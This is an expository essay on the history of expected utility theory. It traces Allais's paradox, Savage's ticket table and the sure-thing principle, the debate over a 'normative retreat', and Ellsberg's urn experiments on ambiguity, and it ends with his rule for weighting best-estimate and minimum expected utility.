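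None of Morlat's four options is certain, so the attraction of a sure thing cannot fully explain such choices, although a 1 percent risk of death comes close to safety. The example is also harder to dismiss as carelessness about small differences in probability, because everyone who chooses a₁ has taken a difference of one percentage point very seriously. Savage cited it in 1954, but hardly anyone remembers it now.

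### Allais's argument in four steps

Mongin reconstructs the *Econometrica* article as a single argument:

1. Expected utility theory does not describe real people, and its own supporters admit this.
2. What remains is whether it describes a rational person. Deriving the theory from axioms cannot settle that, because the same question arises about the axioms.
3. An abstract definition of rationality, one that does not assume the theory, does not imply it either.
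4. People whom everyone considers rational, and who know probability theory well, make choices that conflict with it.

Allais got some support on the second point from the American philosopher Patrick Suppes. In his *Review of Maurice Allais, Critique des postulats et axiomes de l'école américaine* (1959), Suppes compared Savage's axioms to rules of inference in logic. Logicians define a valid argument independently of these rules, roughly as one whose conclusion holds in every possible situation in which the premises hold, and then prove that the rules lead to exactly the valid conclusions. Nobody had defined rational choice independently of Savage's axioms, so nobody could prove that the axioms were the right ones.

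Allais defined a rational man, in the abstract, as one who pursues consistent ends and uses means suited to them. He drew three requirements from this definition. A rational man must be able to rank his options, use objective probabilities where they exist, and respect what Allais called the axiom of absolute preference, which amounts to stochastic dominance.

A person can easily meet all three conditions and still choose as Allais's prudent person does. Suppose a man scores every lottery by the midpoint between its average payoff and its worst possible payoff. In millions of francs, p₁ scores 100, because its average and worst payoffs are both 100. Lottery q₁ has an average payoff of 139 and a worst payoff of 0, so it scores 69.5. Since p₂ scores 5.5 and q₂ scores 25, the man chooses p₁ over q₁ and q₂ over p₂. His scores put all lotteries in order, he uses the stated probabilities, and he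 never prefers a dominated option, because improving a lottery's chances cannot lower its average or its worst payoff.

Suppes found the definition too vague to derive the three requirements from it, so he treated them as three more axioms, and as a weaker set than the Americans'. He thought the subject needed a stronger theory, because even Savage's axioms allow people to start from probabilities that seem plainly irrational. This is a good reason to add rules about belief, but not to accept independence, because a stricter rule does not improve the theory if it condemns reasonable choices.

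A supporter of expected utility could still object that Allais's short list begs the question just as much as a longer one. Mongin conjectures that Allais expected this objection and added the last step to answer it.

### Letting rational people decide

The last step, which Allais called an "experimental definition" of rationality, is to observe the behavior of "men whom one has reason in other respects to believe act rationally". The definition would have been circular if Allais had judged people rational by the way they gamble, so he had to identify them by something else, such as their scientific achievements or general reputation. Once he had done so, he argued, it was up to the American school to show that these people were choosing irrationally.

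Jallais and colleagues find the same type of argument in the eighteenth century. Daniel Bernoulli recommended his rule partly because it agreed with what sensible merchants already did when they insured their cargoes. The French philosopher Condorcet doubted that the rule matched this practice, and proposed studying insurers who had stayed in profit. In both cases, the reason to imitate the experts is that they have succeeded at the kind of decision in question.

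Allais's experts were mainly distinguished scientists who were familiar with probability theory. That is a weaker basis, because mathematical talent doesn't show that someone makes good decisions under risk, and nobody had shown that people who choose p₁ and q₂ do better in life than people who don't. Allais also appealed to prudent businessmen, who he thought weigh the likely gain from a venture against the probability of losing more than some fixed amount. He applied a rule of this type in 1953 and 1954, when he advised an Algerian mining office on exploration and looked for a reasonable compromise between the average gain and the probability of ruin. Jallais and colleagues point out that even with businessmen, someone would have to show that their success came from the rule and not from luck.

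Historians disagree about how far Allais's argument was normative. Heukelom reads Allais as treating every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute directly. Mongin replies that Allais had no reason to refute expected utility as a description of behavior, because he already thought it false and believed his opponents had abandoned it. Mongin's reading fits the conference and the structure of the article better. But Heukelom's reading has some merit, because the experimental definition of rationality makes the norm depend on observations, though only of a select group.

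### Certainty, and chances that affect one another

Observing that respected people choose p₁ and q₂ would carry little weight if they could give no reason for it. Allais offered two.

One of Allais's arguments is that certainty is valuable in itself. In the first choice, a very prudent person takes p₁ because it guarantees a large sum. Neither option in the second choice guarantees anything, so the same person can sensibly use a bolder standard, such as the average payoff.

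A simple preference for safety does not contradict expected utility theory. Clark, in *Allais paradox*, discusses a man who accepts a virtually certain £2 million but refuses a tiny chance of a vast fortune. The gamble has a far higher average payoff, but it would almost certainly ruin him. "Who could claim that such a man is irrational?" Allais asked. A supporter of expected utility need not claim this, because the theory allows for risk aversion.

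The other reason is that the chances within a lottery affect one another's value, even though only one outcome can happen. Allais pointed out that the person has to choose before the draw, when all the chances are still open. Eleven chances in a hundred of winning 100 million have a different value when the other 89 also pay 100 million, which makes the person certain to win it, than when the other 89 pay nothing. Allais raised the same objection to Samuelson, who had defended independence by reasoning from what a person would want once part of the draw was over.

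Mongin thinks people are unlikely to reason like this while choosing, because they would have to compare p₁ with p₂, which are never on offer together. They may well think of it later, when they try to justify their choice. Its advantage is that it covers more cases than the value of certainty, including Morlat's guillotine, where the value of certainty strictly speaking does not apply because nothing is certain.

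Both reasons reflect a more general complaint. Allais believed that money has a psychological value independent of any gamble, and that the American school considered only the average of these values and ignored their spread. A cautious man may accept a lower average to get a smaller spread, and a man who enjoys risk may accept one to get a larger spread. Allais was willing to call the second man imprudent but not irrational. Marschak had argued in 1951 that, under certain assumptions, maximizing expected utility pays in the long run. Allais replied that the long run is irrelevant to most risky decisions because they are isolated events. This reply is fair for someone choosing between p₁ and q₁, a choice nobody expects to face twice, but weaker for an insurance company.

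### Permitted or required?

Allais did not clearly choose between a weak conclusion, that a rational person may sometimes depart from expected utility theory, and a strong one, that in some situations a rational person must depart from it because obeying it would be irrational. He was drawn to the strong conclusion. He wrote that some consequences of the independence principle could be "entirely irrational in some psychological situations", and gave the very prudent individual as his example.

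His two reasons do not support so strong a claim. As Mongin argues, consistency neither requires nor forbids giving great weight to certainty, and the same is true of having a utility curve of a particular shape. So the reasons can show that a person who chooses p₁ and q₂ is not irrational, but they don't show that a person who chooses p₁ and p₂ is irrational.

Mongin sees a possible argument for the strong conclusion in Allais's repeated descriptions of people and not just their choices. Allais's rational man reflects, takes everything into account, and does not change his mind when an opponent challenges him. Suppose a woman has adopted two rules that she is ready to defend. She never gambles with a sum that would make her family secure, and when she is likely to win nothing anyway, she chooses the higher average. These rules require her to choose p₁ and q₂, so choosing p₂ to satisfy an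 axiom would be inconsistent with her own principles. But this argument works only if her rules exclude every choice that fits the theory, and many sensible rules would allow both choices that fit it and choices that don't. Mongin doubts that Allais worked all this out. Jallais and colleagues also quote Allais as writing that "No rule of conduct can be considered as more rational than other", which is hard to reconcile with the strong conclusion.

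The weak conclusion was enough to answer Samuelson, who had claimed at the conference that the axioms follow from the very notion of rationality under risk. Allais needed only a plausible notion of rationality that does not imply the axioms and some violations that a thoughtful person could explain, and he had both. His case was weaker against someone who defends independence by pointing to the consequences of violating it, for example by showing that others could exploit people who do. His evidence also depended on whether his experts would stand by their choices once they saw that these conflicted with the axioms, and Savage, the best known of them, did not.

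### The questionnaire of 1952

Later in 1952 Allais tried to collect evidence more systematically. He mailed a long questionnaire to selected correspondents, including Savage, and gave a shorter version to a seminar he ran in Paris. He published the questions in 1953 but did not analyze the answers until the 1970s because he was busy with other work. The results he published in 1979 cover about a hundred respondents, and he described them as selected findings.

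Allais designed most of the questionnaire to measure the psychological value of money. He asked, for example, whether people's preference for inheriting 10 million francs over nothing was stronger than their preference for inheriting 150 million over 10 million. The paradox and his other counterexamples took up a small part of the questionnaire and a dozen lines of the published results. On the paradox, 46 percent of respondents violated expected utility theory, a lower proportion than on his other examples.

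Mongin lists serious flaws in Allais's questionnaire as an experiment. Allais followed no rigorous principle in selecting his respondents, the two groups did not answer exactly the same questions, and most of the questions were remote from real decisions. His statistics hardly went beyond percentages and averages. In 1954 Edwards, the psychologist who had criticized Mosteller and Nogee, dismissed the questionnaire as unusable.

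The 46 percent figure is therefore poor evidence about people in general, but Allais was asking about rational people. He chose his respondents for their training and reputation, taking them to be rational and knowing that they were competent in probability. By his own definition, their answers should show what rational people do, and they were divided, with slightly more than half of them consistent with expected utility theory. If all of them were as rational as he believed, both ways of choosing are permissible, which supports the weak conclusion and counts against any general version of the strong one. Some of the 46 percent may also have made a mistake that they would have corrected, since Allais did not show them the conflict between their answers and let them decide whether to keep them.

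## Savage's answer to Allais, and how old the normative reading was

Savage reconsidered his answers, and in 1954 he explained in *The Foundations of Statistics* why he had given up one of the choices he made at lunch with Allais. Some supporters of expected utility theory had been arguing since 1950 that it was a standard of reasoning, although according to a common story, supporters took up this normative reading only at about the time of Savage's book, because Allais had refuted the descriptive one.

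### Marschak's "should"

In his first paper on the subject, in 1950, Marschak identified rational behavior with what the axioms require. He was more explicit that summer at a symposium in Berkeley, in *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?* (Marschak 1951). "Moral expectation" is an old name for expected utility. He used "should" as in the question of why a builder should multiply a floor's length by its width, not add them, to calculate its area. People often break such rules, he wrote, but then we say that they "do not act reasonably". He therefore considered choosing a set of rules for reasonable behavior "a problem in logic, not in psychology", and a normative problem, not a descriptive one.

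Marschak looked for a way to check choices under risk against their results, as we can with arithmetic. People who act as if two times two were five will do worse in the long run, and perhaps people who don't maximize expected utility will too. He only sketched this idea, and he thought long-run success would single out expected utility only if the utility function met further conditions. So his comparison with logic rested mainly on the appeal of the axioms.

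He did show that independence was the most important axiom. If a person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and meet one other mild condition, then the person maximizes expected utility if and only if those preferences satisfy independence. He stated independence as a rule for substituting one equally good lottery for another.

One of Marschak's examples also bears on Allais's later point that prudent businessmen weigh the likely gain against the probability of ruin. Marschak gave a firm a utility equal to its profit as long as it survives, and a fixed negative utility if it goes bankrupt. Suppose that this negative utility is −500. Plan A has a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy and otherwise earns 100 on average, while plan B has a 10 percent chance of bankruptcy and otherwise earns 120. The expected utilities are

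A: 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 500 = 94

B: 0.90 × 120 − 0.10 × 500 = 58.

The firm chooses A. If a bankruptcy costs it 50 in money, B has the higher average profit (103 against 98.5), so the firm gives up profit for safety while still maximizing expected utility.

### How Savage persuaded Samuelson

Samuelson, who confidently defended independence in Paris, had opposed it two years earlier. Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, traces his change of mind through his correspondence with Savage, Friedman and Marschak. Between mid-April and early May 1950, Samuelson wrote three papers against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. His view of rational preference was then close to the one Allais later proposed, which required an ordering of lotteries and respect for dominance but not independence. He regarded expected utility as a convenient approximation at best.

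He was also unimpressed by the theory as an account of gambling, and remarked that Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about the subject as Pascal. Heukelom finds a comparison in one of the 1950 papers to the astronomers who kept adding circles to the planets' orbits to save Ptolemy's system.

Savage, Friedman and Marschak spent the next few months trying to change Samuelson's mind, and he rejected several of their arguments. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short post based on Moscati's study, a single sentence in one of Savage's letters finally persuaded him. Savage wrote that if the result of action I is not preferred to the result of action II in any possible event, and the result of II is preferred in at least one, then "any sane preferer would prefer II to I."

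Savage's principle sounds like the dominance principle, which Allais also accepted, but it is much stronger because it leads to the independence axiom. Suppose a woman prefers lottery p to lottery q and must choose between two actions whose results depend on a coin toss. Action I gives her q on heads and a third lottery, r, on tails. Action II gives her p on heads and r on tails. She prefers the result of II on heads, and the results are the same on tails, so by Savage's principle she should prefer II. This is the independence axiom for an even mixture, and the same argument applies to any other proportion.

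The extra strength comes from allowing the result of an action to be another lottery. If results can only be sums of money, the principle does not settle Allais's choice between a certain 100 million francs and a lottery that might pay 500 million or nothing, because either option could turn out better. Accepting dominance for money therefore does not commit someone to accepting it for lotteries.

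Fishburn and Wakker describe the conversion a little differently. In their account, Savage first won Samuelson over with a book-making argument, which shows that a person who violates the condition can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Samuelson then found an argument he liked better. He wrote in 1952 that "much brooding over the magic words" *mutually exclusive* had convinced him, and he described the resulting axiom as a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. The accounts differ over which argument came first and who deserves credit, but both end with essentially the same idea.

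Savage, too, learned from the letters that he had made a mistake. He and Friedman had claimed in 1948 that expected utility follows from a condition weaker than independence, roughly that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better one or worse than the worse one. That condition compares a mixture only with the lotteries in it, whereas independence compares two different mixtures that share a lottery. Samuelson showed Savage that the theory needs the full independence condition, and Savage acknowledged the correction in print in 1951.

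### If only one branch can happen

In Paris, Samuelson defended independence with an argument that he published again that October in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (Samuelson, 1952), without mentioning the objection that Allais had made to it at the conference.

The argument can be stated using the two-stage version of Allais's second choice. Both options share an 89 percent branch that pays nothing. On the 11 percent branch, the first option pays 100 million francs and the second gives the lottery ℓ (ten chances in eleven of 500 million). Only one branch can happen, and if it is the 89 percent branch, the person gets nothing either way. So the choice should depend only on the 11 percent branch, and someone who would rather have 100 million than ℓ should take the first option. The same reasoning applies if the shared branch pays 100 million, as it does in Allais's first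 choice.

Mongin reports that Allais was the only participant to emphasize that Samuelson's argument involves time. The argument replaces the question a person faces with the one they would face after chance had settled which branch they were in. Someone who already knows they are in the lucky 11 percent can have 100 million for certain, and a prudent person will take it. But before the draw neither option guarantees anything, and the same person may prefer a 10 percent chance of 500 million to an 11 percent chance of 100 million. Allais wrote that reasoning from the later point "eliminates an essential component", by which he meant how the chances combine.

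I think the objection succeeds against Samuelson's argument as he gave it.

The fact that only one branch of the lottery can happen doesn't imply that the value of one branch is independent of the others, which is a claim about preferences. But a drawback of Allais's position is that a person who takes the 500 million option, and then learns that the lucky branch has come up, will wish to swap ℓ for the certain 100 million. Defenders of independence later built more careful arguments on such changes of mind.

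### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage restated Allais's problem in dollars, with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. His Gambles 1 and 2 correspond to p₁ and q₁, and his Gambles 3 and 4 to p₂ and q₂. He reported that he had immediately preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and that he could "still feel an intuitive attraction" to both choices. He thought many readers would feel it too.

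He then imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

For tickets 12 to 100, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. The choice matters only for tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 2. In both pairs, Savage was therefore deciding whether to give up $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of winning $2.5 million. He thought this conclusion had "a claim to universality, or objectivity", but that the decision itself was a matter of "purely personal taste". He preferred to keep the $500,000, so he stayed with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Someone who preferred the chance at the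 bigger prize could just as consistently choose Gambles 2 and 4.

Savage wrote that in reversing this preference he had "corrected an error." He granted that in one sense a preference can't be mistaken, but gave an example of a sense in which it can. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and he concludes that he was about to make a mistake.

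Savage's general method was to examine cases in which a theory he had tentatively accepted seemed to lead him astray, and to decide on reflection whether to keep his first impression or accept what the theory implied. Mongin compares this to reflective equilibrium, the method by which moral philosophers adjust principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Savage's method would have allowed him to drop the sure-thing principle instead of his preference for Gamble 4.

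Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine whether a person can really reason in this way. The philosopher John Broome has doubted that believing a principle to be a requirement of rationality is enough to bring someone's preferences into line with it. Savage's reasoning avoids this difficulty because he does not start from the belief that rationality requires him to prefer Gamble 3. He starts from his preferences about the tickets:

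1. Assuming that the ticket is one of 1 to 11, rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4.
2. Assuming that it is one of 12 to 100, just as well Gamble 3 as Gamble 4.
3. The ticket may be one of 1 to 11.
4. So, rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4.

These steps give Savage a new preference without removing the old one. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the old preference faded once he saw the two side by side. Savage had described something similar when he noticed that some of his preferences were circular.

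They conclude that Savage shows how someone can reason their way to satisfying the axiom, but not that everyone who violates it has made an error by their own standards. His first step relies on a preference for the $500,000 that was just as immediate as his original preference for Gamble 4. Someone who sees the gambles as percentages is likely to compare a 90 percent chance of nothing with an 89 percent chance, which look almost equal. If the gambles are described with tickets, the likely comparison is between one chance in eleven of nothing and no chance at all, which look very different. The price of the radio also looks larger or smaller depending on whether the man compares it with the price of the car or with zero. Savage did not explain why one of the comparisons is correct.

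Savage could reply that the table shows exactly which tickets his choice affects, which the percentages don't show. Allais could answer that the last column makes Gamble 1 a certainty, and that Savage has told the reader to ignore that column. The table is therefore most persuasive to people who already think a shared result is irrelevant. It can still help them, since they may not have noticed that the result was shared.

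### Hagen's other way of assigning the prizes

Allais's problem specifies only the probabilities, and Savage chose which tickets would win. The economist Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that other arrangements fit the same probabilities. In this one, the winning tickets for Gamble 4 are 91 to 100:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
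| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2,500,000 |

Gambles 3 and 4 now pay the same only on tickets 12 to 90. Crossing out those tickets no longer makes the two choices identical, because Gamble 4 loses on all eleven tickets that win with Gamble 3. A person can choose Gambles 1 and 4 from this table without violating the sure-thing principle. Allais adopted this objection in his 1979 reply to Savage, and Mongin considers Savage's argument specious because of it.

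Samuelson's argument has the same gap. Suppose a fair coin decides between a weekend in Rome and a bicycle in one option, and between a weekend in Oslo and a bicycle in the other. If tails gives the bicycle in both, the options share a branch. But the first option could give Rome on heads and the bicycle on tails, while the second gives the bicycle on heads and Oslo on tails. The options then share no branch, although the probabilities are unchanged.

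Savage's defenders can close the gap by assuming that only the probabilities of the prizes matter, not which tickets carry them. The same premise links the sure-thing principle to independence. Someone who accepts it is indifferent between the two versions of Gamble 4. If Savage's table leads them to prefer Gamble 3 to Savage's version of Gamble 4, then by transitivity they must also prefer it to Hagen's. This is why transitivity matters in the version of the dispute that *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* proposes.

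Allais can't easily reject the extra premise, because he described his own lotteries only by their prizes and probabilities. Hagen's objection therefore shows that Savage's argument was incomplete, but it doesn't justify choosing Gambles 1 and 4 for someone who cares only about probabilities. That person still has to explain why the shared column in Savage's table should affect the choice. Allais's answer, that chances affect one another's value, doesn't depend on how the tickets are numbered.

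### Was there a normative retreat?

Jallais and colleagues present Savage's normative theory as a response to empirical failures such as the Allais paradox. On their account, once expected utility was a rule for rational choice, a choice that departed from it was a violation of the rule and no longer an exception to a model. Francesco Guala gave a similar account in 2000, and Heukelom gives a milder one. Mongin calls this account the "normative retreat" and suspects that it spread among decision theorists by word of mouth. If it were true, the axioms could still be good advice, but there would be reason to suspect that people had called them advice mainly to protect them from evidence.

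The dates count against the view that the normative reading was a retreat. Marschak plainly described the theory as a norm in his Berkeley paper, which he gave nearly two years before Savage's lunch with Allais. At the Paris conference, Marschak called expected utility "too rigid" as a description and defended it only as a norm. Samuelson said there that he had given up its empirical validity and would defend "its normative interest". This was hardly a retreat, since he had never believed in the theory as a description.

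Savage is the harder case, because in 1948 he and Friedman had presented the theory as a hypothesis about behavior. In Paris he introduced his axioms as "principles of conduct or decision" that nobody would want to violate deliberately, and claimed only that people's behavior would sometimes agree with them. Allais told the conference that Savage "freely concedes his theory is not applicable" to real men, and Savage did not dispute this.

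Savage's remarks in Paris can't alone settle the order of events, because the lunch took place in the same week. The letters of 1950 are better evidence. Moscati finds that the exchange with Samuelson led Savage to revise his original reasons for supporting the theory, and the sentence that persuaded Samuelson was already about what a sane person would prefer. Savage also had close contact with Marschak's circle. *Uncertainty goes mainstream*, a history of how economists came to treat uncertainty as measurable, reports that he presented his work at the Cowles Commission in 1949. It describes his aim as extending logic to uncertain situations, which Marschak had also suggested.

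Savage began to change his emphasis before Allais showed him the paradox, and he did not drop the descriptive reading all at once. In their 1952 article, he and Friedman still used the appeal of the axioms as evidence about how people behave, in nearly the same words that he used in Paris to recommend them as principles of conduct. A weaker version of the retreat story could still be true. Samuelson was attacking the theory in 1950 partly as an account of gambling, and his criticism may have pushed Savage toward the normative reading.

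The historians also disagree about von Neumann and Morgenstern. Jallais and colleagues write that the two men presented expected utility as a descriptive tool with no normative implications. Mongin finds no clear support for the retreat story in their book, where they stress the need to work out what "rational behavior" means. That phrase could fit a descriptive or a normative reading, so the book is weaker evidence than Marschak's paper.

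Heukelom explains the quarrel by arguing that Savage, like von Neumann and Friedman, treated axioms as general characterizations, while Allais treated them as exact claims. If so, a few choices that violated the axioms would not have forced Savage to abandon the theory as a rough description. Most economists did not abandon it either, and by Moscati's dating, expected utility dominated their analysis of individual decisions under risk from the early 1950s until the 1990s.

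## 1957 to 1962: Ellsberg's urns and choices with unknown probabilities

In February 1958 Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist at Harvard, asked Savage to bet on balls drawn from urns whose contents Savage only partly knew. Savage's choices broke the sure-thing principle, as his answers to Allais had a few years earlier. He had corrected those answers, but by Ellsberg's account he kept his choices this time, even though he saw that they conflicted with his own axioms. Allais had attacked expected utility theory for known probabilities, while Ellsberg attacked Savage's extension of it to unknown ones.

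### From Harvard to RAND

Ellsberg is now better known for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, to the press in 1971. He at first supported the axioms. Zappia (2016), in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions*, quotes a 1954 article in which Ellsberg called independence "indubitably the most plausible" condition behind expected utility. He thought then that even people who broke it would probably admit on reflection that they ought to follow it. After three years in the Marine Corps, he returned to Harvard in 1957 on a research fellowship and took up Savage's book. He admired it but doubted that every uncertainty is like the spin of a roulette wheel.

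At first Ellsberg looked for the weakness in other axioms, because he found the sure-thing principle the most plausible. In September 1957 he gave a paper about a man who prefers a round of Russian roulette, with a five-in-six chance of surviving, to both certain life and certain death. Expected utility theory rules this out, since an average of two utilities cannot be higher than both. He never published the paper, but he returned to the example in the last chapter of his doctoral thesis.

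In July 1957 John Chipman, who had supervised Ellsberg's undergraduate thesis, ran an experiment with matches broken into heads and stems. He offered subjects 25 cents for drawing a head from a box. He told them the proportion of heads in some boxes (60, 50 or 40 percent) and showed them only a sample of ten matches from each of the others. In one session they chose between a box with 50 heads and 50 stems and a box whose sample had contained five of each. Chipman wanted to test a version of transitivity, but this comparison is almost the same as one of Ellsberg's. He presented the study in December 1957, and nobody has established when Ellsberg first heard of it. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg acknowledged that Chipman had worked independently and largely before him.

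Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, in the summer of 1959. Zappia writes that Ellsberg looked for examples in his office at RAND, but the first footnote of the 1961 article dates the research to 1957, at Harvard, and Ellsberg had shown Savage the urns more than a year before he arrived. In 1959 and 1960 he tried the urns on seminar audiences at RAND and several universities. RAND issued his paper in August 1961, in a series that its researchers usually wrote for in their own time. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* printed it in November, with a related article by the economist William Fellner and a critical comment by the statistician Howard Raiffa.

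The dates rule out Ellsberg's work at RAND, on deterrence and the chain of command for nuclear weapons, as the source of his idea for the urns. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, claim only that this work must have affected which real decisions he thought relevant. His 1962 thesis, written when he already had the urns, supports this claim. It discusses military research programs, whose planners are unsure even of their future objectives. Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, also describes the thesis's example of intelligence experts who advise the President on the Soviet arsenal, each giving a precise estimate that differs from all the others.

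### Two urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. The known urn has 50 of each color, and the unknown urn may have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A bet names an urn and a color:

| Bet | Red drawn from that urn | Black drawn from that urn |
|---|---|---|
| Red, known urn | $100 | $0 |
| Black, known urn | $0 | $100 |
| Red, unknown urn | $100 | $0 |
| Black, unknown urn | $0 | $100 |

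Most people told Ellsberg that they did not care which color they bet on with either urn. But they preferred the known urn to the unknown one, whether they were betting on red or black. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colors, and others were indifferent.

If preferences between bets with the same prizes reveal probabilities, as Savage held, the majority's choices imply that

P(red from known) > P(red from unknown)

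P(black from known) > P(black from unknown).

Each urn contains only two colors, so the probabilities on each side add up to 1. Adding the two lines therefore gives 1 > 1, which is impossible. A suspicion that the unknown urn has few red balls doesn't explain the choices either, because it would be a reason to bet on black from that urn.

Ellsberg also derived the conflict from the axioms, without using probabilities. Suppose someone labels every ball with its urn and pours all 200 into one large urn. A slightly shortened version of his proof is:

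1. A woman would rather win on a known-urn red than on an unknown-urn red.
2. Add a prize for a known-urn black to both bets. By the sure-thing principle, she would rather win on any known-urn ball than on an unknown-urn red or a known-urn black.
3. Each urn supplied half the balls, so she is indifferent between winning on any known-urn ball and winning on any unknown-urn ball. She would therefore rather win on any unknown-urn ball than on an unknown-urn red or a known-urn black.
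4. Both of these bets pay on an unknown-urn red. Remove that prize from both. By the sure-thing principle, she would rather win on an unknown-urn black than on a known-urn black.

This is the opposite of her other choice. The third step depends on a consistent ordering of bets, so she must violate either that requirement or the sure-thing principle.

The economist Frank Knight, who had distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921, had imagined almost the same comparison and thought that a man who did not know the proportions would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg remarked that if this were so, Knight's distinction would make little difference to how people behave. He found that people would pay somewhat more to bet on the unknown urn after seeing a sample of two or four balls from it, half of them red, but they still preferred the known urn. Many preferred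 the known urn even when it had 49 winning balls and 51 losing ones, so they were not just breaking a tie between bets they thought equally good.

### Three colors

Ellsberg's other problem tests the sure-thing principle by itself, and it is what people usually mean by the Ellsberg paradox. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
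|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People chose between the first two bets and then between the last two. Very often they chose "red" and then "black or yellow". Less often they chose "black" and then "red or yellow".

Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for the three colors, and let $100 have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. Preferring "red" to "black" requires

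r > b.

Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires

b + y > r + y,

and subtracting y from both sides leaves b > r. The less common pair of choices leads to the same contradiction in reverse.

No utilities can fit Allais's choices, given the probabilities he stated. Ellsberg's result is stronger in one way, because its derivation does not use the fact that a third of the balls are red. No probabilities for the three colors can fit the common choices, whatever the utility of money, as long as $100 is better than nothing.

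Yellow has the same role here as tickets 12 to 100 in Savage's table, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn. Hagen's objection to that table, that the prizes could be arranged differently, doesn't apply here because each bet states which colors win. Allais's argument that people value a certain prize doesn't explain the choices either, because all four bets can lose. The bets that most people chose both have a known chance of winning.

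### In search of deliberate violators

Ellsberg took his method from Savage, who had asked readers how they would react if they noticed themselves breaking Savage's rules. According to Zappia, Ellsberg admired Savage for exposing his theory to refutation by any reader. Ellsberg agreed with Marschak that logic can settle whether a set of axioms is consistent, but he thought that whether people accept the axioms as authoritative is a descriptive question.

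Ellsberg therefore put hypothetical choices to people whose judgment he respected and gave them plenty of time. Ordinary experiments also record careless answers, and he joked that in real life a subject would probably turn out to have "a profound color preference". He wanted people to see which axioms their answers broke and decide whether to keep those answers. He later used the term "deliberate violators" for people who understood the axioms, saw the conflict and kept their choices.

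Some leading theorists kept to the axioms, or said they would, including Samuelson, the economist Gérard Debreu, and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard. They tended to trust the axioms over their intuitions and, when in doubt, to treat the unknown possibilities as equally likely. Marschak and Norman Dalkey, who worked at RAND, broke the axioms "cheerfully, even with gusto". Raiffa was inclined to break them but felt guilty and went back to analyze the problem further. Others broke them with regret but persisted, including some who had been committed to the axioms and were dismayed to find that they wanted to violate them. Ellsberg counted Savage among those who persisted "when last tested by me", and added that he had been reluctant to test Savage again.

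Marschak and Savage had done as much as anyone to present expected utility as a norm. Savage had written that a normative theory should not conflict with preferences a person keeps after reflection. If Ellsberg's report is right, the sure-thing principle failed this test for Savage himself, at least on that occasion.

Ellsberg's report doesn't show how common such choices are. He questioned seminar audiences and colleagues under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". He published no counts and had not chosen his respondents at random. Many of them worked on decision theory, no money was at stake, and the person questioning them was arguing for a position. His references to a "majority" or a "very frequent" pattern were impressions. His normative argument, however, requires only that some reasonable people persist in such choices. For that purpose, experts are better than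 a random sample because they are unlikely to have misunderstood the axioms.

Ellsberg's one conclusion about behavior was that people who are inclined to violate an axiom, and on reflection don't want to obey it, probably don't obey it in ordinary life. This is safer than Friedman and Savage's inference that people obey the axioms they approve of, because people are unlikely to keep following a rule that neither attracts them at first nor convinces them later. Ellsberg thought researchers would need controlled experiments to find out how well the axioms predict choices in general.

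### Ambiguity, and a rule for acting on it

Ellsberg concluded that people were responding to the quality of their information as well as to the prizes and the likelihood of winning. He called information ambiguous when it is too scanty, unreliable or conflicting to give someone much confidence in an estimate of the probabilities. Suppose an American who knows nothing about cricket has to bet on which team will bat first, which a coin toss decides. Ellsberg expected him to follow Savage's axioms closely, but would not have been surprised if the man behaved quite differently when he had to bet heavily on England to win the match.

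Theorists already had several rules for choosing in complete ignorance, but none of them fitted the common choices. For example, someone who ranks bets only by their worst payoff, or by a weighted average of their worst and best payoffs, would be indifferent among all four bets on the three-color urn, because each pays either $100 or nothing.

Ellsberg adapted a different rule from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. It starts from all the probability distributions that a person considers reasonable. For each option, the person calculates its expected utility on their best estimate of the probabilities (est) and its lowest expected utility on any reasonable distribution (min). They then choose the option with the highest value of

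ρ × est + (1 − ρ) × min,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents their confidence in the best estimate.

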